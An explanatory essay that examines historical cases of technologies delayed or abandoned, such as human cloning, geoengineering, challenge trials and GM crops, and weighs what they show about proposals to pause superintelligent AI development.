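# Technologies once called unstoppable that were delayed, restrained or abandoned, and what they show about pausing AI

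## What do people claim when they point to technologies that were stopped?

The inevitability claim is that someone will build a given technology whatever anybody decides, so trying to stop it is pointless. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), critics often make this claim against people who want to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Those people usually answer with examples from history. Scientists have cloned many kinds of mammal, yet no one is known to have brought a cloned human to birth. Airlines flew passengers faster than sound for almost three decades and then stopped. The debate has gone on since at least 2000, and much of it is confused because a past case can support several conclusions, some much stronger than others.

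### Versions of the inevitability claim

Andy Grove, who led the chip maker Intel for many years, stated the claim in two forms that are not equivalent. The better-known one is "whatever can be done will be done", which Elevate Society's summary of Grove's 1996 book *Only the Paranoid Survive* attributes to the book. The other is a law he proposed, perhaps half-jokingly, when he retired in May 2005. According to Techdirt's *Grove Retires, Makes Pitch For His Own Moore-Like Law* (2005), the law was "Technology will always win", and Grove added that legal interference can delay a technology but that technology "will flow around legal barriers".

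The first version leaves no room for choice, while the second grants that law can buy time, which is what many advocates of a pause want. Someone who holds the second version could accept every example of a technology held back for twenty years and still say that it could not be stopped. One of Techdirt's readers objected in the comments that there is lots of failed technology. That appeal to history is too weak, since a machine that failed because it was no good doesn't show whether people can refuse a good one.

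Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning, makes an objection that sounds like Grove's but is different. In June 2026 he compared a treaty against superintelligence to banning jet engines in 1920. He had made a similar comparison in 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. TechSpot reported him saying that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. LeCun seems to accept that governments could have banned the jet engine, but to suggest that doing so would have been foolish, because nobody yet understood the machine and the ban would have lost them a useful one. A list of stopped technologies does little to answer that objection. An advocate of a pause would need a case in which people stopped a technology before it worked and were right to do so.

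People also dispute whether 1920 is the right year for the comparison. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, proposed a treaty of this kind the same month in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). He thinks that within a few years superintelligence may take so few resources to build that no one could monitor the work. If so, governments that wait to understand superintelligence before acting will act too late.

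Belief that a technology is inevitable can have effects even if it is false. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". If ministers and investors all assume that someone will build a technology, none of them has much reason to try restraint.

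### From Joy's "relinquishment" to the campaigns of 2026

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for restraint in an April 2000 magazine essay about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He saw no workable defense against their dangers and wrote that "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment", by which he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, quotes the line in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) and notes that Joy drew on the history of arms control for nuclear and biological weapons.

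Within weeks, the philosopher Max More used the same history to argue against him. The Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them medical benefits and military power. More pointed out that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He put the chances of global relinquishment at "practically zero" and thought partial relinquishment worse than none, since it would disarm responsible developers while others continued. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's *Promise and Peril* (2000) also held that the developments were inevitable, and asked for ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

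Joy and More judged the same record by different standards. Non-proliferation failed if the aim was to keep every further state from getting the bomb, but it looks much better if the aim was to have fewer nuclear states than there might have been. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and states abandoned most of them. However, many of Joy's successors think one builder of superintelligence would be enough for disaster, so by their own reasoning More's stricter standard seems to apply.

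The best-known application of these examples to AI is Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022). Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, was writing for people who already feared AI but who, in her experience, had hardly considered slowing it down. She suspected that they saw this as "a radical and unheard-of move". She listed ten examples, most of them technologies that had moved far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics, and that she guessed had substantial economic value. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, recreational drugs, some medical research, and nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons. Human cloning and the genetic manipulation of people are also on the list. She found it notable that countries barely pursue these two, even without any explicit agreement not to.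 The list ends with softer examples, namely ethics rules for research on human subjects and fields that scientists avoid out of embarrassment. She concluded that people commonly slow technologies on purpose, even out of caution that is probably excessive.

Her criterion is slowness, so her list includes technologies that still went ahead. Several states built nuclear weapons, and American companies frack on a very large scale. She also concedes that the weapons on her list may not be useful. The list is therefore better evidence for her heading for this part of the essay, "Restraint is not radical", than for the idea that a technology can be stopped outright.

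Anthony Aguirre's *Close the Gates* (2024, first posted in November 2023) gives a narrower set of examples. He says humanity chose not to develop, or chose to stop advancing, human cloning, human germ-line engineering (changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the change), eugenics and advanced bioweapons. He concludes that people should make the same choice about AI significantly beyond today's most capable systems, and proposes an indefinite limit on the computation used to train any one system. He also concedes, as advocates seldom do, that armies themselves chose not to raise cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, and that the record of anyone preventing a major power from getting a technology it strongly wants "isn't great". His plan therefore begins with the United States and China each deciding, for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence.

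Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argued for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give the widest range of examples. In an online supplement, *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they take nuclear fission as the classic example, since no private company may enrich uranium without government oversight. They also cite regulation of new drugs, medical devices, housing, broadcasting, childcare and pest control, and the licensing exams that American states require of hairdressers. They think much of this regulation is bad. In their view, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kills more people by delaying medicines than it saves, and the United States more or less destroyed its own nuclear power industry. They conclude that governments can impede progress but have been doing so in the wrong places.

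A hairdressing exam shows that governments can attach conditions to an activity, which is far short of ending it, so the argument depends mostly on the fission example. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves raise the objection that people associate nuclear plants with atomic bombs and AI with ChatGPT. They grant that this is true for now, but reply that the obstacle is public ignorance of the threat rather than an inability to act on it.

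By 2026 campaigners were using the reply to support legislation. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and Britain, and Miotti followed his treaty proposal with an article titled *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). The treaty proposal cites nuclear non-proliferation as its precedent. People doubted that governments could cooperate on that too, Miotti writes, and "there has been no nuclear detonation in conflict since 1945". That fact concerns the use of nuclear weapons, but a treaty against superintelligence would have to prevent it from being built. The record on preventing the building of nuclear weapons is mixed, and Joy and More read it very differently.

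Some advocates are more careful. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker lists the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The speaker then tells the audience to conclude only that such things "have been done before to some extent", not that the proposed treaty would be normal.

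### What a past case can prove

A past case can serve as an existence proof, showing that something can happen but not how often. People also use past cases to suggest a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs among all comparable cases, or to find a blueprint, a method that others could copy.

One entry from Grace's list shows how these claims differ. She writes that the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although it was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. If she is right, a government can hold back research of great medical value for about three decades. The case doesn't give a base rate, which would require knowing how many other vaccines the FDA could have blocked but didn't. It also doesn't provide a blueprint for AI, because the FDA could stop the trials only because anyone who wanted to test a vaccine on people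 in the United States already needed its permission. AI developers did not need such permission in mid-2026, when, by Miotti's account, the US government's reviews of new models before release were voluntary.

A single true counterexample refutes the claim that "whatever can be done will be done," so even one case is useful. But few careful critics rely on such a broad claim. More's argument was about particular technologies with very large medical and military benefits, and a past case counts against it only to the extent that it resembles the technology in question.

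Grace's word "commonplace" is a claim about how often people slow technologies, but her list cannot show this because she did not count the technologies that people let proceed. Maas thinks the usual error is to undercount restraint. People remember the weapons that states built and forget the proposals that states dropped, so he thinks the known cases are probably too few. He has gathered about 160 candidates, though he says many still need much further analysis. Both biases are probably real. Longer lists of stopped technologies will not show which is larger, because that also depends on how many comparable technologies went ahead.

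Maas says history does not provide a blueprint for restraining AI. Some projects that a single country gave up needed long development with an uncertain payoff and no profitable product along the way. Others had one institution in charge, or a public that disliked them. He finds these features absent or weaker in AI.

### Ban, moratorium, stall and pause

Restraint means holding back a technology that people could have pursued, for any length of time and by any means. The word covers quite different events, and campaigners' lists mix them together.

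A ban is a legal prohibition with no set end, though it can still be lifted, as the strep A rule was. A moratorium is an agreed or ordered stop meant to last until a set date or until a condition is met, like the one Grace credits to the early researchers on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). A stall is a slowdown or halt that results from cost, regulation, litigation or falling demand rather than from a decision to slow or stop the technology.

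In AI debates, a pause is a halt to developing systems more capable than today's, usually with existing systems left in use. Yudkowsky and Soares mean this when they say that ChatGPT would not have to go away. Legally, a pause could be a ban or a moratorium, and campaigners' wording does not always make clear which they want. The declaration *Say No To Reckless AI*, from the 2026 campaign Stop the Race to Replace Humans, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. That is a moratorium, though its conditions might never be met. A stall could also halt AI for a while. Advocates can hardly ask a legislature for a stall, but regulation may cause one.

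### Five tests for each case

How much a past case helps either side depends on the answers to five questions. A case may fail one and still be instructive, so a score out of five would mislead.

1. Was the technology feasible? Nobody can hold back what nobody could have built. The ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned stayed on the drawing board, which makes it weaker evidence than a machine that someone had tested. Hindsight can also mislead here: Maas warns that when a state drops a project, later observers tend to assume it would never have worked.

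2. Was it valuable to those who gave it up? Grace points out that nobody makes useless machines, and there is no temptation in them to resist. She puts any AI that would ruin its own makers in the same class. What counts for this test is the value that the people deciding expected at the time, and AI companies expect a great deal.

3. Did concern about harm stop it, rather than cost? The two are often hard to separate, since safety rules cost money. Maas attributes the end of nuclear-powered aircraft to both. A technology that people dropped because it lost money shows that commercial pressure can run out. It does not show that anyone can turn down a profitable one.

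4. Did the restraint bind everyone who mattered? Those who matter are the people able to build the technology and to cause the harm. For many products one country's regulator can protect that country's public. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, everyone on earth with enough computing power matters. The binding force need not be a law or a treaty, as Grace's example of human genetic manipulation suggests.

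5. Did it last? Electric cars held as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, lost it, and came back about a century later. Grove's 2005 version of the inevitability claim predicts that sort of ending for every restraint. For someone who wants a moratorium, the relevant period is shorter: the restraint has to hold until its conditions are met. Grace complains that people who worry about AI treat any halt short of forever as "essentially zero time", when a delay of some definite number of years may be worth a good deal.

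## How many technologies have really been held back?

Two collections of cases come closest to an answer. Matthijs Maas has a longlist of about 160 candidates, and AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, has a much shorter list with stricter criteria. Neither is a finished study, and they count different things.

### How the two surveys work

Maas set out to cover restraint whether one actor chose it alone, several actors agreed on it, or outsiders imposed it. He rates how strong the restraint was in each case and how well the case carries over to advanced AI, and calls these ratings subjective.

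An essay in Verfassungsblog distinguishes technologies that arrived late from projects that people deliberately abandoned. It gives six causes of lateness. Sometimes nobody noticed an easy improvement, as when weavers worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. Sometimes people misread the law. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The other causes are cultural taste, government policy (Japan's Tokugawa shogunate banned firearms for 250 years), bureaucratic infighting, and earlier technical choices that drew money elsewhere. Such choices may have delayed neural networks, the basis of today's AI, by several decades.

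Maas's figure of 160 includes technologies that were delayed as well as ones that people refused, so only some of them are cases of restraint. No weaver turned down the flying shuttle, for example.

AI Impacts studies "resisted technological temptations", cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but didn't pursue it because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. According to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then choose a promising one and answer a standard set of questions about it. By October 2023 the questions were still unpublished, and the researcher Jeffrey Heninger had completed three case studies, on geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven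 more candidates that the group had not investigated, including airships and dietary restrictions.

The same page gives rough estimates of the value forgone. For nuclear power, the estimate is $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. For geoengineering, it is $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. For challenge trials, it is $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives, from COVID-19 alone.

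These gains would go mostly to society as a whole, but a technology is a temptation only if particular people or groups stand to gain from it. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concedes that the real temptation in these cases might have been nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance.

### Stratospheric geoengineering

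The gap between social and private gain is widest for geoengineering, in particular spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, plus perhaps $100 billion or less in side effects such as weaker solar power. The benefits would be in the trillions. But one large country acting alone would gain only about $10 billion a year more than it does from its present climate policies, between a hundredth and a thousandth of what the world would gain. A coastal city could build levees for the same money or less. Oil companies would roughly break even and risk a backlash.

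Opposition to geoengineering began among scientists. Before 2006 climate scientists treated the subject as taboo, and journals published one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, an eminent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 journals were publishing more than 50 a year. Outdoor experiments remained blocked because most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, so government agencies rarely funded it, and environmental groups campaigned against individual proposed tests.

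Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, describes the two best-known attempts. Harvard researchers planned a test flight in northern Sweden that would have released no particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, published a letter against it, and about a month later Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold. The British SPICE project ended in 2012 after an open letter that more than 50 organisations eventually signed, but its lead scientist said the reason was a conflict of interest over a patent. Harrison thinks public pressure probably decided the Swedish case and is much less sure about the British one.

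Geoengineering does best on the third of the five tests, because it is cheap and so cost can't explain why nobody uses it. It does less well on feasibility. AI Impacts thinks it would work and that its risks are much smaller than those of unchecked warming, but governments want evidence from outdoor experiments first. Opponents have blocked those experiments, citing the lack of proof that the method is safe.

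No state had tried to implement geoengineering by 2023, though small operators did release particles. The American start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons in Mexico that each carried less than ten grams of sulphur, while an airliner emits about 100 grams a minute. Mexico banned such experiments in January 2023. Everyone able to change the climate therefore held back without a formal moratorium, but any large country could have ended that restraint alone.

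### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to see whether a vaccine protects them, instead of waiting for people to catch the disease as in an ordinary trial. Many people proposed challenge trials during the COVID-19 pandemic to save time. According to AI Impacts, nobody ran one for a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several by the usual route.

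Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports an estimate that early challenge trials would have brought licensing forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life. Both ends of that range work out to 720,000 years of life a month, so the range is wide only because the time saved is uncertain. The Actuary Magazine's *Human Challenge Studies* offers a guess that a four-month head start would have saved at least 200,000 to 300,000 lives.

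These figures assume that researchers could have prepared such trials quickly. *A bioethical case against using human challenge trials for COVID-19* (2021) disputes that challenge trials would have helped, and points out that ordinary trials had already produced several vaccines faster than ever before. Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, traces three major efforts to set up challenge studies in 2020 and 2021, and judges that the risk to volunteers of deliberate infection with a new and deadly virus was "not low".

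AI Impacts dates the restraint to 1974, when an American law created institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on people. It thinks such boards err towards refusal because people blame them for approving trials that go wrong but rarely for blocking trials that would have gone well.

However, researchers never gave up the method. AI Impacts counts at least 60 challenge trials worldwide between 1970 and 2018. PharmaVoice reports about 30 new ones a year now, around 2 per cent of infectious-disease trials, and rising. Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* calls them standard practice for testing vaccines against malaria, dengue and yellow fever, and indispensable to a recent malaria vaccine.

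So the method is clearly feasible, and concern about harm was the main reason it was held back. The second test is the difficult one, because it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more by selling vaccines two months earlier. On the fifth test, the restraint on COVID-19 trials lasted only until the first one went ahead, but by then the period when the trials would have been most useful had passed. A restraint of about a year can be decisive if the technology is only tempting for a short time.

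### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops pass the first test more easily than the other two cases, because farmers outside Europe have grown them on a large scale for decades. Europe restricted them, with what Harrison describes as a de facto moratorium in the late 1990s. He counts this as a case of activists prevailing over strong commercial interests, and estimates that protest made the moratorium 30 to 50 percentage points more likely.

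Harrison says plainly that that estimate is a guess, made after a few hours' reading on each case. His original definition also assumed that the protests had made the outcome certain. A reader commented on *Efficacy of AI Activism* that an event can happen without having been bound to happen, and the summary now compares the chances with and without protest.

Whether Europe gave up much is harder to say. AI Impacts lists GM crops among the candidates it has not investigated and gives no value for them. The companies that wanted to sell the seed lost a market, but the governments and shoppers who chose the restraint could still buy ordinary food. The result of the fourth test depends on the harm. A European rule protected most of what mattered to people worried about what they ate or what grew in neighbouring fields, but the moratorium would have been almost useless if the worry had been that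 one modified plant anywhere could ruin the world's agriculture. Much of the restraint has lasted, though it may not hold for newer gene-edited crops.

### Why the lists are both too short and too long

Maas argues in Verfassungsblog that the lists are too short. His own survey can contain only publicly documented cases, and some abandoned projects left no records that anyone has read. Other technologies are so completely absent today that nobody thinks to ask whether someone once considered them. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by Heninger, gives an extreme example. American antitrust law broke up the telephone monopoly behind Bell Labs, which invented the transistor, and the lab's research community fragmented. Heninger finds it plausible that some technologies don't exist as a result. That may well be true, but nobody could name or count those technologies.

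Critics think the lists of restrained technologies are too long because they include some that were simply worse than the alternatives. Maas wrote that American drivers turned away from electric cars in the early 1900s because petrol cars seemed more masculine and suited touring. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, replied that the energy density of batteries had risen about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. If batteries were still that poor in 1990, those of 1905 could probably explain the electric car's failure without a cultural cause. Culture could still have played a part, since short range helped make the cars seem feminine, but he thought that chain of causes too long and its effect too weak. He seems to be right that poor batteries were the main cause, and if so, the electric car is not an example of restraint.

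The claim has spread anyway. A year later, Harrison repeats the masculinity explanation among his own examples of restraint, along with the cancelled Soviet computer network that Maas also lists. Several lists may agree because their writers copied from one another.

Restraint is also easiest to find where it requires giving up the least. *What does it take to ban a thing?* repeats a story in which a British colonel said Norway favoured banning a weapon "because they don't have any."

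### Ten cases under the five tests

Maas's essay sorts deliberately abandoned projects into ten numbered groups. The table takes one entry from each, to avoid choosing cases that suit a conclusion, and rejects a case at the first test it fails, which is stricter than the tests were meant to be. The tests are whether the project was (1) feasible, (2) valuable to those who gave it up and (3) stopped over harm, and whether the restraint was (4) binding on everyone who mattered and (5) lasting. The second column gives Maas's explanation, and the two verdicts apply the tests strictly and generously.

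| Case | Why it ended, by Maas's account | Strict verdict | Lenient verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur, an American plan for missile defence in space | Risk and treaty commitments | Fails 1: nobody had shown it would work | Passes |
| American weather control in the Vietnam era | Treaties | Passes | Passes |
| Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb | No cause given | Fails 1: a design on paper | Passes |
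| National nuclear weapons programmes | No single cause | Fails 4: other states have the bomb | Fails 4 |
| "Death dust" radiological weapons | No cause given | Fails 2: the same states had better weapons | Passes |
| OGAS, a Soviet "internet" | A committee stopped it | Fails 3: no concern about harm | Fails 3 |
| Biological weapons programmes | Slowed or limited in effect | Fails 1: technical trouble | Fails 4: secret Soviet work |
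| Project Westford, copper needles in orbit for military radio | No cause given | Fails 2: satellites did the job | Passes |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Risk and cost | Fails 3: cost | Passes |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, an American project for "machines that think" | Money moved to applied computing | Fails 1: out of reach at the time | Fails 1 |

On the strict reading, six cases pass the first test, four of those pass the second, two of those pass the third, and one of those, weather control, passes the fourth and fifth. On the lenient reading, the numbers left after each test are nine, nine, eight, six and six.

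Most of the difference comes from a few judgements on which reasonable people disagree. For Teller's bomb, a strict reader would require a working device before counting it, while a lenient one would heed Maas's warning about hindsight. The classification of biological weapons changes for a different reason. In his later review, *Advanced AI Governance*, Maas reports that programmes run by the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo met practical problems that published science did not solve. These programmes therefore look more like failures than refusals.

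The totals also depend on which entry is counted from a group. Maas's ninth group includes French hovertrains, which he says were abandoned because of conflicts of interest among the state elite. Counting them instead of nuclear-powered aircraft lowers the lenient total from six to five. The strict total drops from one to zero if American generals thought weather control had gained them little, because it then fails the second test. All six technologies in the lenient total were state projects, mostly military, and none was a product that a company was already selling at a profit.

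### Why there is no base rate

Neither survey counts the comparable technologies that went ahead, and it isn't obvious which ones would belong in such a count.

Mustafa Suleyman, who now leads Microsoft's AI work, compares AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which are used throughout the economy. According to Harrison, Suleyman argues in his book *The Coming Wave* that these technologies nearly always spread in the end. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727 and Japan's rulers shut out foreign technology for almost 300 years, but both eventually relented. Harrison thinks this is the wrong comparison for restraint. Lone inventors developed many of the older general-purpose technologies, whereas a few very rich companies build frontier AI. The Luddites also feared for their jobs, while today's protesters fear catastrophe. He prefers cases such as nuclear weapons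 and GM crops, whose backers or dangers are more like AI's. The rate of lasting restraint is close to zero in Suleyman's set and much higher in Harrison's, partly because Harrison looked for cases in which protest might have worked.

Heninger's comparison group is "scary-sounding" technologies. AI Impacts gives no rate for how often these were held back, and he acknowledges that most technologies never face a ban or crippling rules. People may also remember a technology as scary because regulators once restricted it, so its place in the group may depend partly on whether it was restricted.

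The total depends just as much on what is treated as one case. Maas counts abandoned nuclear weapons programmes as one entry out of ten. Counted separately, the abandoned national programmes would make at least sixteen entries by his figures, outnumbering the other nine. Most of the pauses Heninger knows of have lasted about 50 years, but many are still running, so their final length is unknown.

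Some kinds of restraint can be counted. *Moratorium Nation* lists 222 local moratoria on data centres and energy projects in the United States, most of them set for six to twelve months. Researchers can find these because councils adopt them as dated legal documents. To work out how often councils adopt moratoria, researchers would also have to count the places where a council could have adopted one and didn't.

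Forecasters have used the lists anyway. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) counts a deliberate slowdown of AI among the obstacles in its forecast, and cites examples from biological weapons to consumer genetic tests, which were off the American market from 2013 to 2017. It adds that Venezuela, Canada and Libya pump less than half as much oil, relative to their reserves, as the leading producers. These examples show that politics can slow things down, but a forecaster can't use them to tell whether the chance for AI is 5 per cent or 50.

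### What researchers use the comparisons for

Even if history can't provide odds, it may still be useful in other ways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works to see how scholars use the most popular comparison for AI, nuclear technology. The review covers only that technology, including weapons, power plants, treaties and Cold War politics, so it doesn't show how past technologies in general compare with AI. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language papers and reports, checked their reference lists for more, and kept works that explicitly drew lessons for AI from a nuclear case or theory.

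The works fall into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Hatz finds the works on domestic safety rules fairly optimistic, since AI regulators could adapt practices from nuclear safety regulation. Writers on international institutions are more doubtful. Many of them discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and most stress that software is harder to monitor than uranium.

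Comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. The comparison supplies concepts for describing rivalry between states, such as deterrence, and warnings, such as the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once made similar ones. These uses don't require the nuclear case to be typical, but they also don't show how likely a pause on AI would be to hold.

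Hatz's selection rules also introduced a bias, because they excluded works that made no explicit recommendation for AI. A paper concluding only that the nuclear record offers no lessons would probably not have qualified. Some of the included works acknowledge the limits of their method. Toby Ord, who wrote about the Manhattan Project, notes that we can't tell from history what would have happened otherwise, and Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the 1946 proposal, acknowledge that they are reasoning from a single case.

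## Why has no human been cloned?

Katja Grace and Anthony Aguirre both count human cloning among the technologies people have held back from. The example appeals to advocates of a pause because many people once wrote that a human would certainly be cloned soon, yet as of late 2026 nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human. But for much of that time scientists didn't know how to clone a human, and by the time they perhaps did, few people stood to gain much from it.

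### From body cell to lamb

The review *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* describes how researchers clone mammals. They remove the chromosomes from an unfertilised egg, then fuse the egg with a somatic cell (an ordinary body cell, such as a skin cell) from the animal they want to copy. The egg now contains that animal's full set of chromosomes. Researchers then use electric pulses or a chemical to make it start dividing as if a sperm had fertilised it.

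After several divisions the egg becomes a blastocyst, an embryo of 64 to 200 cells. In reproductive cloning, researchers place the blastocyst in a womb, hoping for a birth. In research cloning, they never place it in a womb and instead take it apart to grow embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any tissue. The National Academies' *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) points out that journalists often called both procedures "human cloning". This confusion later seriously hindered attempts to pass a law.

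A team at the Roslin Institute in Scotland reported the first clone of an adult mammal, the sheep Dolly, in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* (1997). The donor cell came from the udder of a ewe that had died years earlier. The often-quoted 277 attempts were fused eggs. According to the National Academies' *Animal Reproductive Cloning Data Tables on Reproductive Cloning Efficiency and Defects*, 29 of them grew into embryos fit to transfer, which led to one pregnancy and one lamb.

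Dolly was healthy, but many later clones were not. In one sheep experiment, 11 of 14 cloned lambs born alive soon died. In an experiment with cells from a 13-year-old cow, 26 of 28 fetuses were miscarried. In another cattle experiment, four of the fetuses that researchers examined came from surrogate mothers that had died late in pregnancy.

### The predictions of 1997 to 2002

For a 2024 essay, Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of the internet, went through old issues of the technology magazine WIRED and found its writers repeatedly arguing for human cloning between 1997 and 2002. In June 1997 Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, called fear of clones a form of racism. The March 1998 cover showed a blond child, supposedly a clone, to advertise a short story in which biologists defy the government and secretly clone a girl. In the same issue Richard Seed, a physicist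 who had announced that he would clone a human before any law could stop him, wrote, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will."

The February 2001 cover predicted that a human would be cloned within 12 months. In the same issue, Michael Bishop, president of the cloning company Infigen, said that someone had surely done it already because the work was "too bloody easy". Infigen lost a patent dispute in 2003 and shut down.

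Other people claimed to have succeeded. Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, recalls that the fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos both said they had started cloned pregnancies, though neither ever announced a birth. Clonaid, a company founded by the Raëlian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve in December 2002 and by 2004 claimed 14 clones. It refused to let outsiders test the children, and few people believe it.

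Karpf thinks enthusiasts called cloning inevitable so that they could argue about when it would come and avoid arguing about whether anybody should want it. According to him, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, does the same when he says that somebody else will build human-level AI if his company doesn't. Karpf may be right about people's motives, but a motive can't make a prediction false. The twelve-month forecast has failed, while Seed's had no date and so can't fail. Scientific American's *Cloning of a Human*, written after all of these claims had come to nothing, still says that human cloning "seems inevitable".

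### What the laws cover

The first American response was narrow. In his *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997), dated 4 March, President Bill Clinton forbade every federal agency to spend money on cloning people. Earlier limits on embryo research did not bind all agencies or clearly cover embryos meant to be implanted in a womb. The order did not apply to private laboratories. In his *Remarks Announcing the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997), Clinton only asked them for a voluntary moratorium while his bioethics commission studied the question.

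Five years later the National Academies panel judged that a voluntary system would not be enough. It unanimously supported a ban with substantial penalties, since some groups had already announced plans to clone people and private fertility clinics had many of the tools. The proposed ban was closer to a moratorium, because the panel wanted a scientific review within five years. It would reconsider the ban only if cloning looked likely to be safe and effective and a national debate favoured a change.

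Congress has not banned human cloning. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* describes the rival bills. Some would have prohibited all cloning of human embryos, others only putting one in a womb, and neither side would accept the other's version. A rough count on the Lifeboat Foundation's website lists 15 states that ban reproductive cloning. Even without a federal ban, the Food and Drug Administration shut down a laboratory that the Raëlians ran in West Virginia.

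Other countries moved faster. In November 2001 the High Court in London ruled that embryos made by nuclear transfer fell outside Britain's fertility law, which left the regulator unable to block cloning. Within three weeks Parliament passed the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*, which made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. The ban is now part of Britain's general fertility law. Australia's *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act 2002*, as amended, lets scientists create cloned embryos under licence but not implant them. The Center for Public Integrity's *Lobbying, old-time politics block legislation on human cloning* reported that Japan, India and most European countries had banned cloning or regulated research on it even before these two laws.

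Only one treaty binds its members on human cloning. Article 1 of the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being with the same nuclear genes as another, living or dead. It came into force in March 2001. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 24 states that had ratified it by November 2025. Nine more, including France and Italy, had signed but not ratified it. Britain, Germany and Russia had not signed, nor had any of the non-European countries invited to, such as the United States and Japan. A member can leave on about three months' notice. Grace wrote that countries barely pursue cloning even without an explicit agreement. That is true of most of the world, but those 24 states do have an agreement.

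The United Nations tried and failed to agree on a worldwide treaty against cloning babies, largely because countries disagreed about research cloning. In November 2003, delegates voted 80 to 79 to postpone the debate for two years, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. The General Assembly eventually adopted the non-binding *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* explains that Britain and many others voted no because the text made no exception for research, while the Bush administration had pushed for a ban on every kind of cloning. Few people in Congress or at the UN defended cloning babies, but the law against it failed in both places because it was tied to the dispute over research cloning.

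### Cloned monkeys in 2018 and 2024

Whether biology was enough to stop everyone depends on the date. When WIRED's writers were predicting clones, human and monkey eggs divided only a few times after nuclear transfer and then died. Greely reports that Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs before it derived stem cells from cloned monkey embryos in 2007. In 2008 a small Californian company, Stemagen, reported five cloned human embryos but did not grow stem cells from them. Mitalipov's group derived stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, partly by adding caffeine to the culture. Neither group tried to start a pregnancy.

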